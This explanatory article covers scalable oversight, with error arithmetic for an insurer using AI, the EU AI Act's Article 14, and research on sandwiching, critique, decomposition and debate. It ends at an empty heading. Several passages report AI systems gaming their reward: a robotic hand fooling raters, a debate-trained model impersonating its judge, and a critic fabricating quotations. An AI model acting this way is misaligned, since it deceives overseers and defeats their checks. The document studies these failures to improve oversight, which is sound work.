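# Scalable oversight: human supervision that keeps pace with AI

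## Why human checking falls behind AI output

Scalable oversight is supervision of AI that stays reliable as the AI's work grows in volume and difficulty. Researchers treat it as a problem because the supervisors are people. An organization can usually double an AI system's output the same day by buying more computing time, but doubling the amount of careful checking takes about twice as many trained people. Checking some output also requires knowledge that few people have.

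Developers use human judgments of AI output to train a system, and the organizations that later use it have staff check some of what it produces. Both stages can run short of human attention and expertise.

### Human judgment in training

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts by learning to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model that has to complete "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first, its guesses are close to random. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and its predictions improve over millions of sentences. But a model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily do what a user asks, so developers add a further stage called post-training, where much of the human judgment comes in.

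*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a version of this stage that became a standard method. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, for a set of about 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers with no human judging them, and training made the language model more likely to produce answers that scored well.

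The recipe already stretches scarce human judgment, because people judge some answers and a reward model trained on their judgments covers the rest. But the reward model learns what people approve of, including their mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. It learned to move between the viewers and the object instead, because the people rating it saw flat images and couldn't tell the difference.

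Developers have since reduced the human share of this work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes methods that replace human preferences with feedback from another AI, because human labeling doesn't scale. It also describes methods that take the reward from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Where no such check exists, the two dominant forms of supervision are preference judgments and rubrics (written scoring criteria), according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). But people are still involved, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs the company gives to outside workers.

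### One day at an insurer

Once an AI system is in use, its mistakes affect people. In health insurance, for example, a wrong decision can deprive a patient of treatment, and insurers make large numbers of decisions. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey by insurance regulators in which 84 percent of 93 companies used AI or machine learning. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* points to press investigations of algorithms that insurers used to deny claims rapidly. Some legislatures have responded by requiring a person to check AI outputs before or after they take effect. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that from January 2027, Georgia will forbid AI to issue a denial until a qualified person has reviewed the case.

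Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 5 percent of them wrong, which makes 500 errors. The staff can review 1,000 claims a day, picked at random, so they see about 50 of the errors. If they notice 90 percent of those, they stop about 45, and the other 455 or so take effect.

The share of all errors that come before a reviewer is the *reach* of the arrangement, here 50 out of 500, or 10 percent. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that the reviewer detects, here 90 percent. An *escaped error* is one that takes effect because no one saw it or because the reviewer missed it. The three fit together in one line:

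escaped errors = all errors × (1 − reach × catch rate) = 500 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.90) = 455

Of the 455 escaped errors, 450 were in claims that nobody opened. Reviewers who never missed anything would therefore bring the total down only to 450, while doubling the staff at the old catch rate would bring it to 410. To stop half of the errors, the staff would have to read about 5,600 claims a day. Choosing claims better than at random would raise reach without any hiring. (The arithmetic ignores the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer overturns a decision that was right.)

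This example assumes an error rate of 5 percent, which a real insurer would have to measure. To do that, it needs *ground truth*, the correct answer established independently of both the system and the reviewer. Without it, the insurer knows only that its staff found 45 errors in 1,000 claims, so it would put the error rate at 4.5 percent and count the five missed errors as correct decisions.

Appeals provide some ground truth, but not a representative sample. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a study of Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of American public insurance for older people, in which nearly 82 percent of appealed refusals to authorize treatment were overturned. It adds that patients appeal only a small fraction of claim denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82 percent figure can't be applied to all refusals,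 and patients have little reason to appeal a claim that the insurer wrongly paid. Some tasks may have no ground truth. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers compared sets of four AI-written texts themselves and agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time.

### Too much to check, and too hard to judge

Suppose the claims double to 20,000 a day and the staff stay the same. There are now 1,000 errors and the reviewers still stop 45, so 955 get through. This is the *volume problem*, in which there is more output than people have time to check. It can arise even when each output is easy to check. If a shop's AI answers 4,000 customer emails a day about refunds and delivery dates, any clerk can check one answer in a minute, but checking them all would take about 67 hours.

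In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) gives the condition for substantive review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. At the insurer, V × L starts out at ten times C. Hiring raises C, but if the load compounds, this delays a shortfall less than one might expect. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30 percent a year, doubling capacity postpones by 2.6 years the moment when load overtakes it, since 1.3 to the power of 2.6 is about 2. Postponing it another 2.6 years would require doubling capacity again, which takes twice as many new reviewers as the previous doubling.

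Naito assumes the growth rates, and the conclusion depends on load growing faster than capacity over the long run. Naito intends the argument for places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Patent offices seem to fit. Applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An insurer fits less well, because its claims roughly follow the number of people it covers.

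Overloaded reviewers can also spend less time on each item, which lets them check more items but makes them miss more of the errors in each. This can still increase the total number of errors they catch. If the insurer's staff halve their time per claim and get through 2,000 of the original 10,000, those claims will contain 100 errors, and the staff will catch more than before as long as they find over 45 percent of them. Whether they would has to be tested. Naito cites evidence from patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

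The *competence problem* arises when AI output is too hard for the available people to judge, however much time they have. Suppose a manager who can't read Japanese has an AI translate a contract into Japanese. Even with a whole week to check this one document, she can't tell whether the translation is right.

Casper and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for training. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as a problem that better methods could address, but they class the inability to judge difficult tasks as a fundamental limit, because people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and extended time. Their evidence includes a 2022 experiment in which people checked AI-written summaries with no time limit and missed more than half of the critical errors. This result is only suggestive, because haste could have caused some of the misses even without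 a time limit.

The insurer would face the competence problem if the number of claims stayed at 10,000 but the claims shifted from routine prescriptions to gene therapies and rare diagnoses. In this example, the staff would catch 30 percent of the errors, down from 90 percent. The example generously assumes that the AI still gets only 5 percent of the claims wrong.

| Situation | Errors | Claims reviewed | Reach | Catch rate | Stopped | Escaped |
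|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 45 | 455 |
| Twice the claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 45 | 955 |
| Harder claims | 500 | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 15 | 485 |
| Ordinary claims, all reviewed | 500 | 10,000 | 100% | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| Harder claims, all reviewed | 500 | 10,000 | 100% | 30% | 150 | 350 |

With ordinary claims, enough hiring would reduce the errors that escape review to 50 a day. With harder claims, the same hiring would leave 350. The competence problem is also harder to notice. When the number of claims doubles, the staff still find 45 errors per 1,000 claims reviewed, and a manager can use that rate to estimate roughly how many errors are getting through. When claims get harder, the staff find only 15 per 1,000, so the AI appears to be making a third as many errors.

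Software teams now face both problems in code review, where a colleague reads a programmer's change to shared code before it goes in. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Among those who had worked in the field before AI-assisted coding, 56 percent said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Overly large changes had become more common for 60 percent and less common for 13 percent. On the competence side, 40 percent met subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26 percent less often. Interviewees described changes that passed their tests and fixed the fault in question, but did harm elsewhere that only someone with deep knowledge of the product would spot. One such fix introduced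 a new fault in how nearly all users view their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in.

The evidence for the volume problem is the stronger of the two because those answers are so lopsided. But they are recollections from the 9 percent of invited developers who responded, all at one company, and those who felt swamped may have been more likely to respond. Of those asked, 78 percent said AI tools had improved the quality of their own reviewing, although Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used the tools had less trouble keeping up.

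In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. In the open-source AI projects they examined, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 percent between early 2024 and mid-2026. For changes with no detectable AI involvement, the share that a person formally reviewed stayed near 80 percent, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Cleaner code may explain part of that fall, but it is also what one would expect if people kept approving changes and read them less closely.

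The insurer's starting position fits their argument, since its staff can judge every claim, yet 455 wrong decisions a day still take effect. But the argument is about experts, and many reviewers aren't experts in what they review. The manager with the Japanese contract had a competence problem from the first page. She can hire a translator, and the insurer can send its gene-therapy claims to specialists. Specialists are much scarcer than ordinary reviewers, though, so if enough of those claims arrive, the insurer has a volume problem again.

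## What scalable oversight means

Researchers usually trace the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which describes five research problems related to AI accidents. The paper used the term for one of them, the volume problem, in which the designer can tell good work from bad but can't check it closely very often. In 2022, a group that included two of the same researchers used the term for the competence problem, and it now has both senses.

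### A limited budget of attention

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of its work would be how happy the user is after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. But a robot may need thousands of practice attempts, and at three hours each, inspecting even 1,000 of them would take about a year and a half of full-time work. So the designer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals can mislead, because the floor also looks clean when the robot hides the mess under a rug or throws out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers. Asking people whether they have lost anything could reveal the missing phone, but they wouldn't want to be asked every hour.

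Amodei and colleagues say the designer has a "limited oversight budget", and they suggest using it for a few careful judgments while a less demanding substitute covers the rest. They build on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training makes those that earn a high score, or reward, more likely. Normally the system sees its reward for every attempt, or "episode". In their version it sees the reward for only a small fraction of episodes, though researchers still judge it on all of them. The episodes with visible rewards can be chosen at random, or the system can request rewards where it would learn the most from them.

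The aim is for the robot to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a reward. If it ignored the episodes without one, it would learn very slowly, so it has to work out which easy-to-get signals predict the careful judgment, and under what conditions. It might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed evaluation, and later that a check for visible dirt does too and takes even less effort. Amodei and colleagues expected this to discourage hiding the mess, since a hidden mess makes the easy signal useless as a guide to the real reward, but this only works if the careful inspection covers hiding places such as under the rug.

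"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a first experiment in which an AI agent gets its reward on only a random 10 percent of episodes. It proposed using a simple task, such as balancing a pole, and said success was quite likely. It also suggested training a model to predict the missing rewards. The reward models that developers now train on human rankings serve much the same purpose.

### Systems that outperform their supervisors

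Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising models that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". They want supervision that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its supervisors don't or is deliberately misleading them. Even a careful human answer may be wrong in this setting, whereas in the office example a few hours of human attention gave the right answer and the difficulty was rationing that attention.

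In one example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also a lot of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The group aren't allowed to ask a doctor or look anything up. They could ask the question in several ways and accept only the answers that stay the same, but a model might consistently repeat a popular mistake.

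The two problems are hard to separate in practice. In one of the two tasks in Bowman and colleagues' own experiment, participants lacked time because they had only five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

Later writers often cite the 2016 paper but use the 2022 meaning. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Amodei and colleagues with the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, although the 2016 discussion is about expense. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both problems, describing AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) that work faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the term a third meaning, research that aims to have AI agents monitor other AI agents. This is one method of supervision,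 and it may or may not prove reliable.

Whether AI companies already use scalable oversight can depend on the definition. Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That may well be right for techniques aimed at the competence problem, such as debate, in which AIs argue for and against a claim and a person judges. But the 2016 sense includes reward models, which have been standard for years, so in that sense the claim would be wrong.

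### Escaped errors as a measure

Scalable oversight has to stay reliable in the face of both problems. To make "reliable" exact, the insurer's arithmetic needs a general form. Let N be the number of outputs, e the share of them that are wrong, a the reach and s the catch rate. Then

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − a × s)

The formula assumes that someone corrects every error a reviewer detects, and it treats all errors as equally bad.

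Dividing by N gives the escape rate, e × (1 − a × s), which is 4.55 percent at the insurer. As the AI does more work, oversight could keep this rate constant or meet a much stricter standard and keep the number of escaped errors constant. The table shows what each standard would require if the AI gets 5 percent of claims wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors in the claims they review.

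| Claims a day | Claims reviewed | Escaped errors | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 455 | 4.55% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 955 | 4.78% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 910 | 4.55% |
| 20,000 | 12,100 | 455 | 2.28% |
| 91,000 | 91,000 | 455 | 0.50% |

If claims double, the insurer needs twice the staff to keep the rate of uncaught errors steady, but about twelve times the staff to keep the number of uncaught errors at 455 a day. At 91,000 claims a day, the staff would have to read every claim to stay at that number. Beyond that volume, hiring more reviewers wouldn't be enough, because they miss a tenth of the errors in the claims they read. The insurer would need reviewers who catch more errors or an AI that makes fewer.

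Which standard makes sense depends on the harm. A policyholder cares about the rate, since it is her chance of getting a wrong decision that nobody corrects. The number matters more when a single error can do enormous or irreversible damage. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying data beyond recovery without a reviewer stopping it. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one such loss is about 1 percent. Over a million actions it is about 63 percent, although the rate hasn't changed. (This treats the errors as independent. Copies of one model may well make the same mistake, in which case the losses would come less often but several at a time.)

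### What happens as AI improves

N rises because people give more work to better systems. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the results.

As AI systems improve, their error rate on any given task should fall. But people also give better systems harder tasks, so the overall error rate may fall slowly or not at all.

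Reach falls unless reviewing capacity grows as fast as output. If reviewers pick R outputs at random, then a = R/N, and the formula becomes e × (N − R × s). At the insurer that is 0.05 × (10,000 − 900). If R stays fixed, review offsets the errors in 900 claims however large N gets, and each additional claim adds 0.05 errors on average. People may also choose to review less of the output. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

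The catch rate is the hardest to predict. It probably falls as a system stops making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones remain, and as reviewers get used to a machine that is nearly always right. Reviewers may also lose skill, or never acquire it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at reading and debugging code. But an AI assistant can also point reviewers to errors they would have missed, and much of the research on the competence problem tries to raise the catch rate this way.

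Suppose the insurer's AI halves its error rate to 2.5 percent while the number of claims doubles to 20,000. It still makes 500 errors a day. The staff still read 1,000 claims, which now contain only 25 errors, and they catch 60 percent of those because the errors are subtler. They stop 15 errors and 485 escape, 30 more than before. The escape rate has nearly halved, from 4.55 to 2.43 percent, so each policyholder is better off. But the improvement is entirely due to the AI, because the share of errors that the staff stop, a × s, has dropped from 9 percent to 3 percent. An organization that tracks only escaped errors could therefore miss a sharp decline in its oversight for as long as the AI keeps improving, and find out when the AI is given a kind of case it handles badly.

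Supervision during training complicates this because it is meant to lower e before anyone uses the system. Some of the AI's improvement may therefore come from good oversight at an earlier stage.

### Borderline cases

A reviewer who opens every claim and approves them all has a reach of 100 percent but a catch rate of zero, so by the formula all 500 errors escape. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, yet the insurer's records would show that every claim was reviewed. Habit can push real reviewers partway toward approving everything, and approval records alone won't reveal it. To detect it, the insurer has to know the ground truth for some of the claims the reviewers approved.

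Randomly checking one output in a million would be useless to the insurer. It would cover one claim every 100 days and find an error about once in five and a half years. But if a company's AI produces 10 billion outputs a year, the same rule yields 10,000 checks, enough to estimate a 5 percent error rate to within about half a percentage point. The checks still stop almost nothing directly, but they can help if someone acts on the estimate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls it systemic oversight when people watch a system's behavior over many cases and then retrain or redesign it, and real-time oversight when they correct single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight lowers e for future outputs but does not change a × s. It is poorly suited to very rare disasters, which a one-in-a-million sample would almost certainly miss.

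Now suppose a second AI checks all 10,000 of the insurer's claims, detects 60 percent of the errors and corrects them with no person involved. Then 200 errors escape, less than half as many as with the human staff. Stopping so many more errors is a good reason to call this oversight, but the 60 percent figure holds only for the kinds of claims on which people measured it. If the claims change, the catch rate can drop without anyone noticing. The two AIs may also share blind spots, and *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the related point that an AI monitor is open to the same risks as the agents it monitors. The cleaning robot's dirt check has the same weakness, so it needs an occasional careful inspection to back it up. An automatic checker can be part of scalable oversight if people keep measuring how much it catches, because otherwise nobody can know how well it works.

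The last case is a person who can stop a system but can't judge its work. The manager with the Japanese contract can refuse to sign it, but she has no basis for deciding whether she should. Gaube and colleagues hold that intervention requires both the understanding to see when action is necessary and the control to carry it out. A stop button alone still has some value. If the insurer's AI starts denying every claim, anyone can see that something is wrong. If complaints reveal a subtler fault, stopping the system limits how many more claims it affects, but a stop button doesn't help with faults that nobody discovers.

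### Related terms and Article 14

"Human in the loop" describes a person's place in a process, and usually means that the system can't act until that person approves. A reviewer who approves everything is still in the loop, so having a human there doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Requiring approval can also make the volume problem worse. If the insurer's staff had to approve every claim with their usual care, 9,000 claims a day would go undecided.

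Monitoring means observing a system's behavior and comparing it with some standard. Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into monitoring and intervention. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not itself prevent them. For example, a monitor may flag a wrong denial only after the patient has gone without treatment.

Human oversight is the broader term. Gaube and colleagues define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. An arrangement could meet that definition at today's workload but fail at ten times the workload, whereas scalable oversight has to remain effective as the workload grows.

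Human oversight is also a legal requirement in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text, under which developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

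- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it adequately;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. Two people looking at the same blurred photo will often make the same mistake, so the true figure is probably higher.

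None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the new dates. Requirements for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Requirements for AI in products already covered by the EU product laws in Annex I now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

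Most of Article 14 concerns the catch rate and the power to intervene. Only the two-person rule fixes how much people have to check, and no part sets a minimum catch rate. A regulator could argue that reviewing 5 percent of decisions isn't effective oversight, but the article gives no figure to support that. It also requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, only to make awareness of automation bias possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Workload is presumably part of that context, and the organization that uses the system mostly controls it.

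The insurer would probably fall outside Article 14 even if it operated in Europe. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists AI that assesses risks or sets prices for health insurance as an example of a high-risk system, but the same category doesn't cover AI that handles claims. An AI that helps a public authority decide who gets unemployment benefits is high-risk. These classifications may still change, because the Commission has until August 2027 to publish its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

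## Can a weaker judge check stronger work?

The insurer's staff catch 30 percent of the errors in gene-therapy claims, and more time wouldn't help them. Research on the competence problem tries to raise the share of errors caught without making every reviewer an expert. It relies on three premises: that checking work is easier than producing it, that help from AI makes checking easier still without misleading the judge, and that both remain true as the AI gets further ahead of the people judging it. The evidence for each premise is weaker than for the one before it.

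### Checking and doing

A Sudoku may take half an hour to solve but a minute to check. Computer scientists believe many problems are like this, although nobody has proved it (this is the P versus NP question). *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the difference a generation-verification gap and finds it elsewhere too. People can recognize a name on a list that they couldn't recall, and readers can see that Shakespeare writes well without being able to write like him.

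Davidson and colleagues tested the factual version on language models. They invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight open models on them. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves, and they kept that ability longer when they were later trained on unrelated facts. But when the team changed a fact and trained a model on the new version, the model could give the new answer while still accepting the old one as correct too, so it would let outdated answers through if used as a checker.

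These experiments compare two abilities of the same model, but for a weaker judge to oversee a stronger system, checking the work must be easier than doing it by enough to make up for the difference in ability. A ten-year-old can check an adult's Sudoku because the rules fit in a sentence, but can't check an adult's tax return.

Checking work can also take much of the knowledge or effort needed to do it. To review a change to an unfamiliar program, a reviewer has to know what the rest of the program requires, which is much of what the author needed to know. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the fix that broke a mail product had passed its tests and review. In mathematics, a judge who finds a flaw in the working may still have to solve the problem to learn whether the final answer is right, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in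 RLAIF*.

Omissions are especially hard to check because the reviewer has to think of the missing material herself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys and asked language models to find them. The models spotted wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Subtracting the models' false alarms on flawless keys leaves detection rates of about 30 percent for wrongly included answers and 9 percent for missing ones, and the 9 percent isn't clearly different from zero. The study tested only AI models in one setup, so people might do better. Still, the insurer's staff would probably find it easier to catch a denial that misquotes the policy than one that leaves out the exception under which the patient qualifies.

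### Proofs that a computer checks

In formal mathematics, people can check a proof with almost no effort. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose an AI proves a conjecture about prime numbers in ten million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second without a break would take almost four months, but a computer can check every line, so nobody has to read the proof to know that the steps are valid.

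Checking a proof with a computer program is close to the most a weak judge can do. The program couldn't have found the proof, but it can reliably check each step no matter how clever or dishonest the author is, as long as the program has no bugs.

People still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement is usually short and mathematicians agree on what it means. It is harder for software. Suppose an AI proves that a library, code that other programs reuse, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Someone who hears only that a proof exists might assume that the library also computes the right answers, which would need a separate proof.

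Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that when software turns an informal argument into a formal one, the resulting theorem may not match the original claim. AI models also aren't yet reliable at writing down what counts as correct. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models wrote test suites for programming tasks, and the suites accepted only 19 to 42 percent of the correct solutions because the models had invented requirements that nobody had stated. The same models turned exact rules into working checks almost perfectly when the prompt contained them, but had trouble when the requirement existed only as prose and examples.

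Most requirements are like that. The insurer could prove that its software never denies a claim without citing a clause of the policy. But it has no formal definition of a medically necessary treatment, so it can't prove that the software identifies one correctly, and somebody has to judge those cases.

### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could use an AI they couldn't fully trust to answer questions that were too hard for them. They used a design called sandwiching, proposed by Ajeya Cotra in 2021, which needs a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts score the results only at the end. This puts the participants in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that the experts can tell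 them afterward whether they succeeded.

The team simplified the design by using existing answer keys instead of experts and by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it. Five people answered difficult exam questions from the MMLU test, and five others answered questions about long stories under the five-minute limit. Each person answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone, and saw the correct answer after each one.

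| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result alone on both tasks, and 18 and 28 points higher than unaided people. Their notes explain some of the gain. They asked for individual facts before the actual question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them early. They restarted the chat and put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up in the text.

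The figures leave out one participant from each group. Working alone, these two scored 84 and 89 percent, far above the others and above the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues couldn't entirely rule out cheating but thought it more likely that the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Excluding them makes sense for this design, because people who don't need the assistant can't show whether it helps those who do. But it makes it harder to see when the assistant is useless, and it leaves four people per task.

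Showing participants the correct answers is the more serious departure from real oversight. It let them learn which strategies worked, and nobody can give that feedback when the answers are unknown. But their accuracy hardly improved from the first half of the assisted questions to the second, so the feedback may have had little effect on their scores.

The results on confidence are more worrying. On the exam questions, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54 to 80 percent, slightly above their accuracy. When the weighted vote had 99 percent confidence, the highest the scale allowed, its answer was right only 81 percent of the time for exam questions and 88 percent for stories. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims because they sounded plausible. A reviewer who feels certain has little reason to ask for a second opinion, so these errors would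 probably go unnoticed.

### Critics and small checks

In a chat, the person has to work out what to ask. Critique does some of that work by having an AI look for flaws. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, the same model criticized the solution in a separate role, and a weaker model gave a verdict. In the comparison setup, the solver argued for its solution without a critic. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The score rose mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

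In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judge also tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, and both problems appearing together, it's impossible to tell which mattered more.

The insurer would have the same problem. Its staff review 1,000 of the harder claims a day and catch 15 of the 50 errors in them. Suppose an AI critic objects to 35 of the 50 wrong decisions, but also to 95 of the 950 right ones. Staff who accept every objection would stop 35 errors and overturn 95 correct decisions. To do better, they have to tell the good objections from the bad, which may be easier than judging a whole claim if each objection points to a line in the file.

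Decomposition means breaking a claim into parts small enough for a person to check. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an AI asserts that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer can't take in the whole schedule, but she can compare one speaker or room requirement with her records. Choosing requirements at random prevents the AI from steering her toward the parts that are fine. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks ten, checking 12 gives her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If it breaks only one, she has to check 48 for the same chance.

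She'll also make mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, one failed check is enough to reject the claim. If she wrongly fails a sound requirement 2 percent of the time, a perfect schedule has a 78 percent chance of passing 12 checks, but only a 38 percent chance of passing 48. So decomposition works well when a claim is wrong in many places, but not when it has a single well-hidden flaw. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error, given figures for how reliably the person checks, but their simulations used only language models, so we still lack those figures for real reviewers.

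Arguments are also harder to split into parts than schedules. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AIs debate in front of a weaker judge. They hoped the debater with the true answer could lead the judge to the exact point where the other side's case fails, so that the judge would have to settle only that point.

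*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people as judges, in five experiments with 507 participants. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Combining the judges' answers after the debate in a vote weighted by confidence gave the best result, 65.3 percent correct.

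Guessing between two answers gives 50 percent accuracy. The debate group started below that, so part of its 16-point gain could come from misinformed people becoming unsure and guessing. The group finished nearly 8 points above guessing, which is some evidence that debate led people toward the truth. That accuracy is far below what the insurer would need to decide a single claim, though a large number of such judgments might be useful for training.

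Training mostly uses AI judges, and debate had mixed results for them. In tests without planted beliefs, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, a drop that was almost certainly not due to chance.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model through debate. The model solved competition-style math problems and earned its reward when a weaker AI judge accepted the solution. Without a critic, it learned to persuade the judge instead of getting the answer right. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. The team also trained the same model to play a critic, with a reward for convincing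 the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of new problems solved peaked at 74.7 percent and didn't fall afterward. The peak was 72.6 percent without the critic, and a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 percent.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. It won on almost every problem by writing at great length, until the team imposed word limits. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. So the premise that AI help doesn't mislead the judge can hold, at least in mathematics, but making it hold took careful design and known correct answers to measure against.

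### Specialists who can only say no

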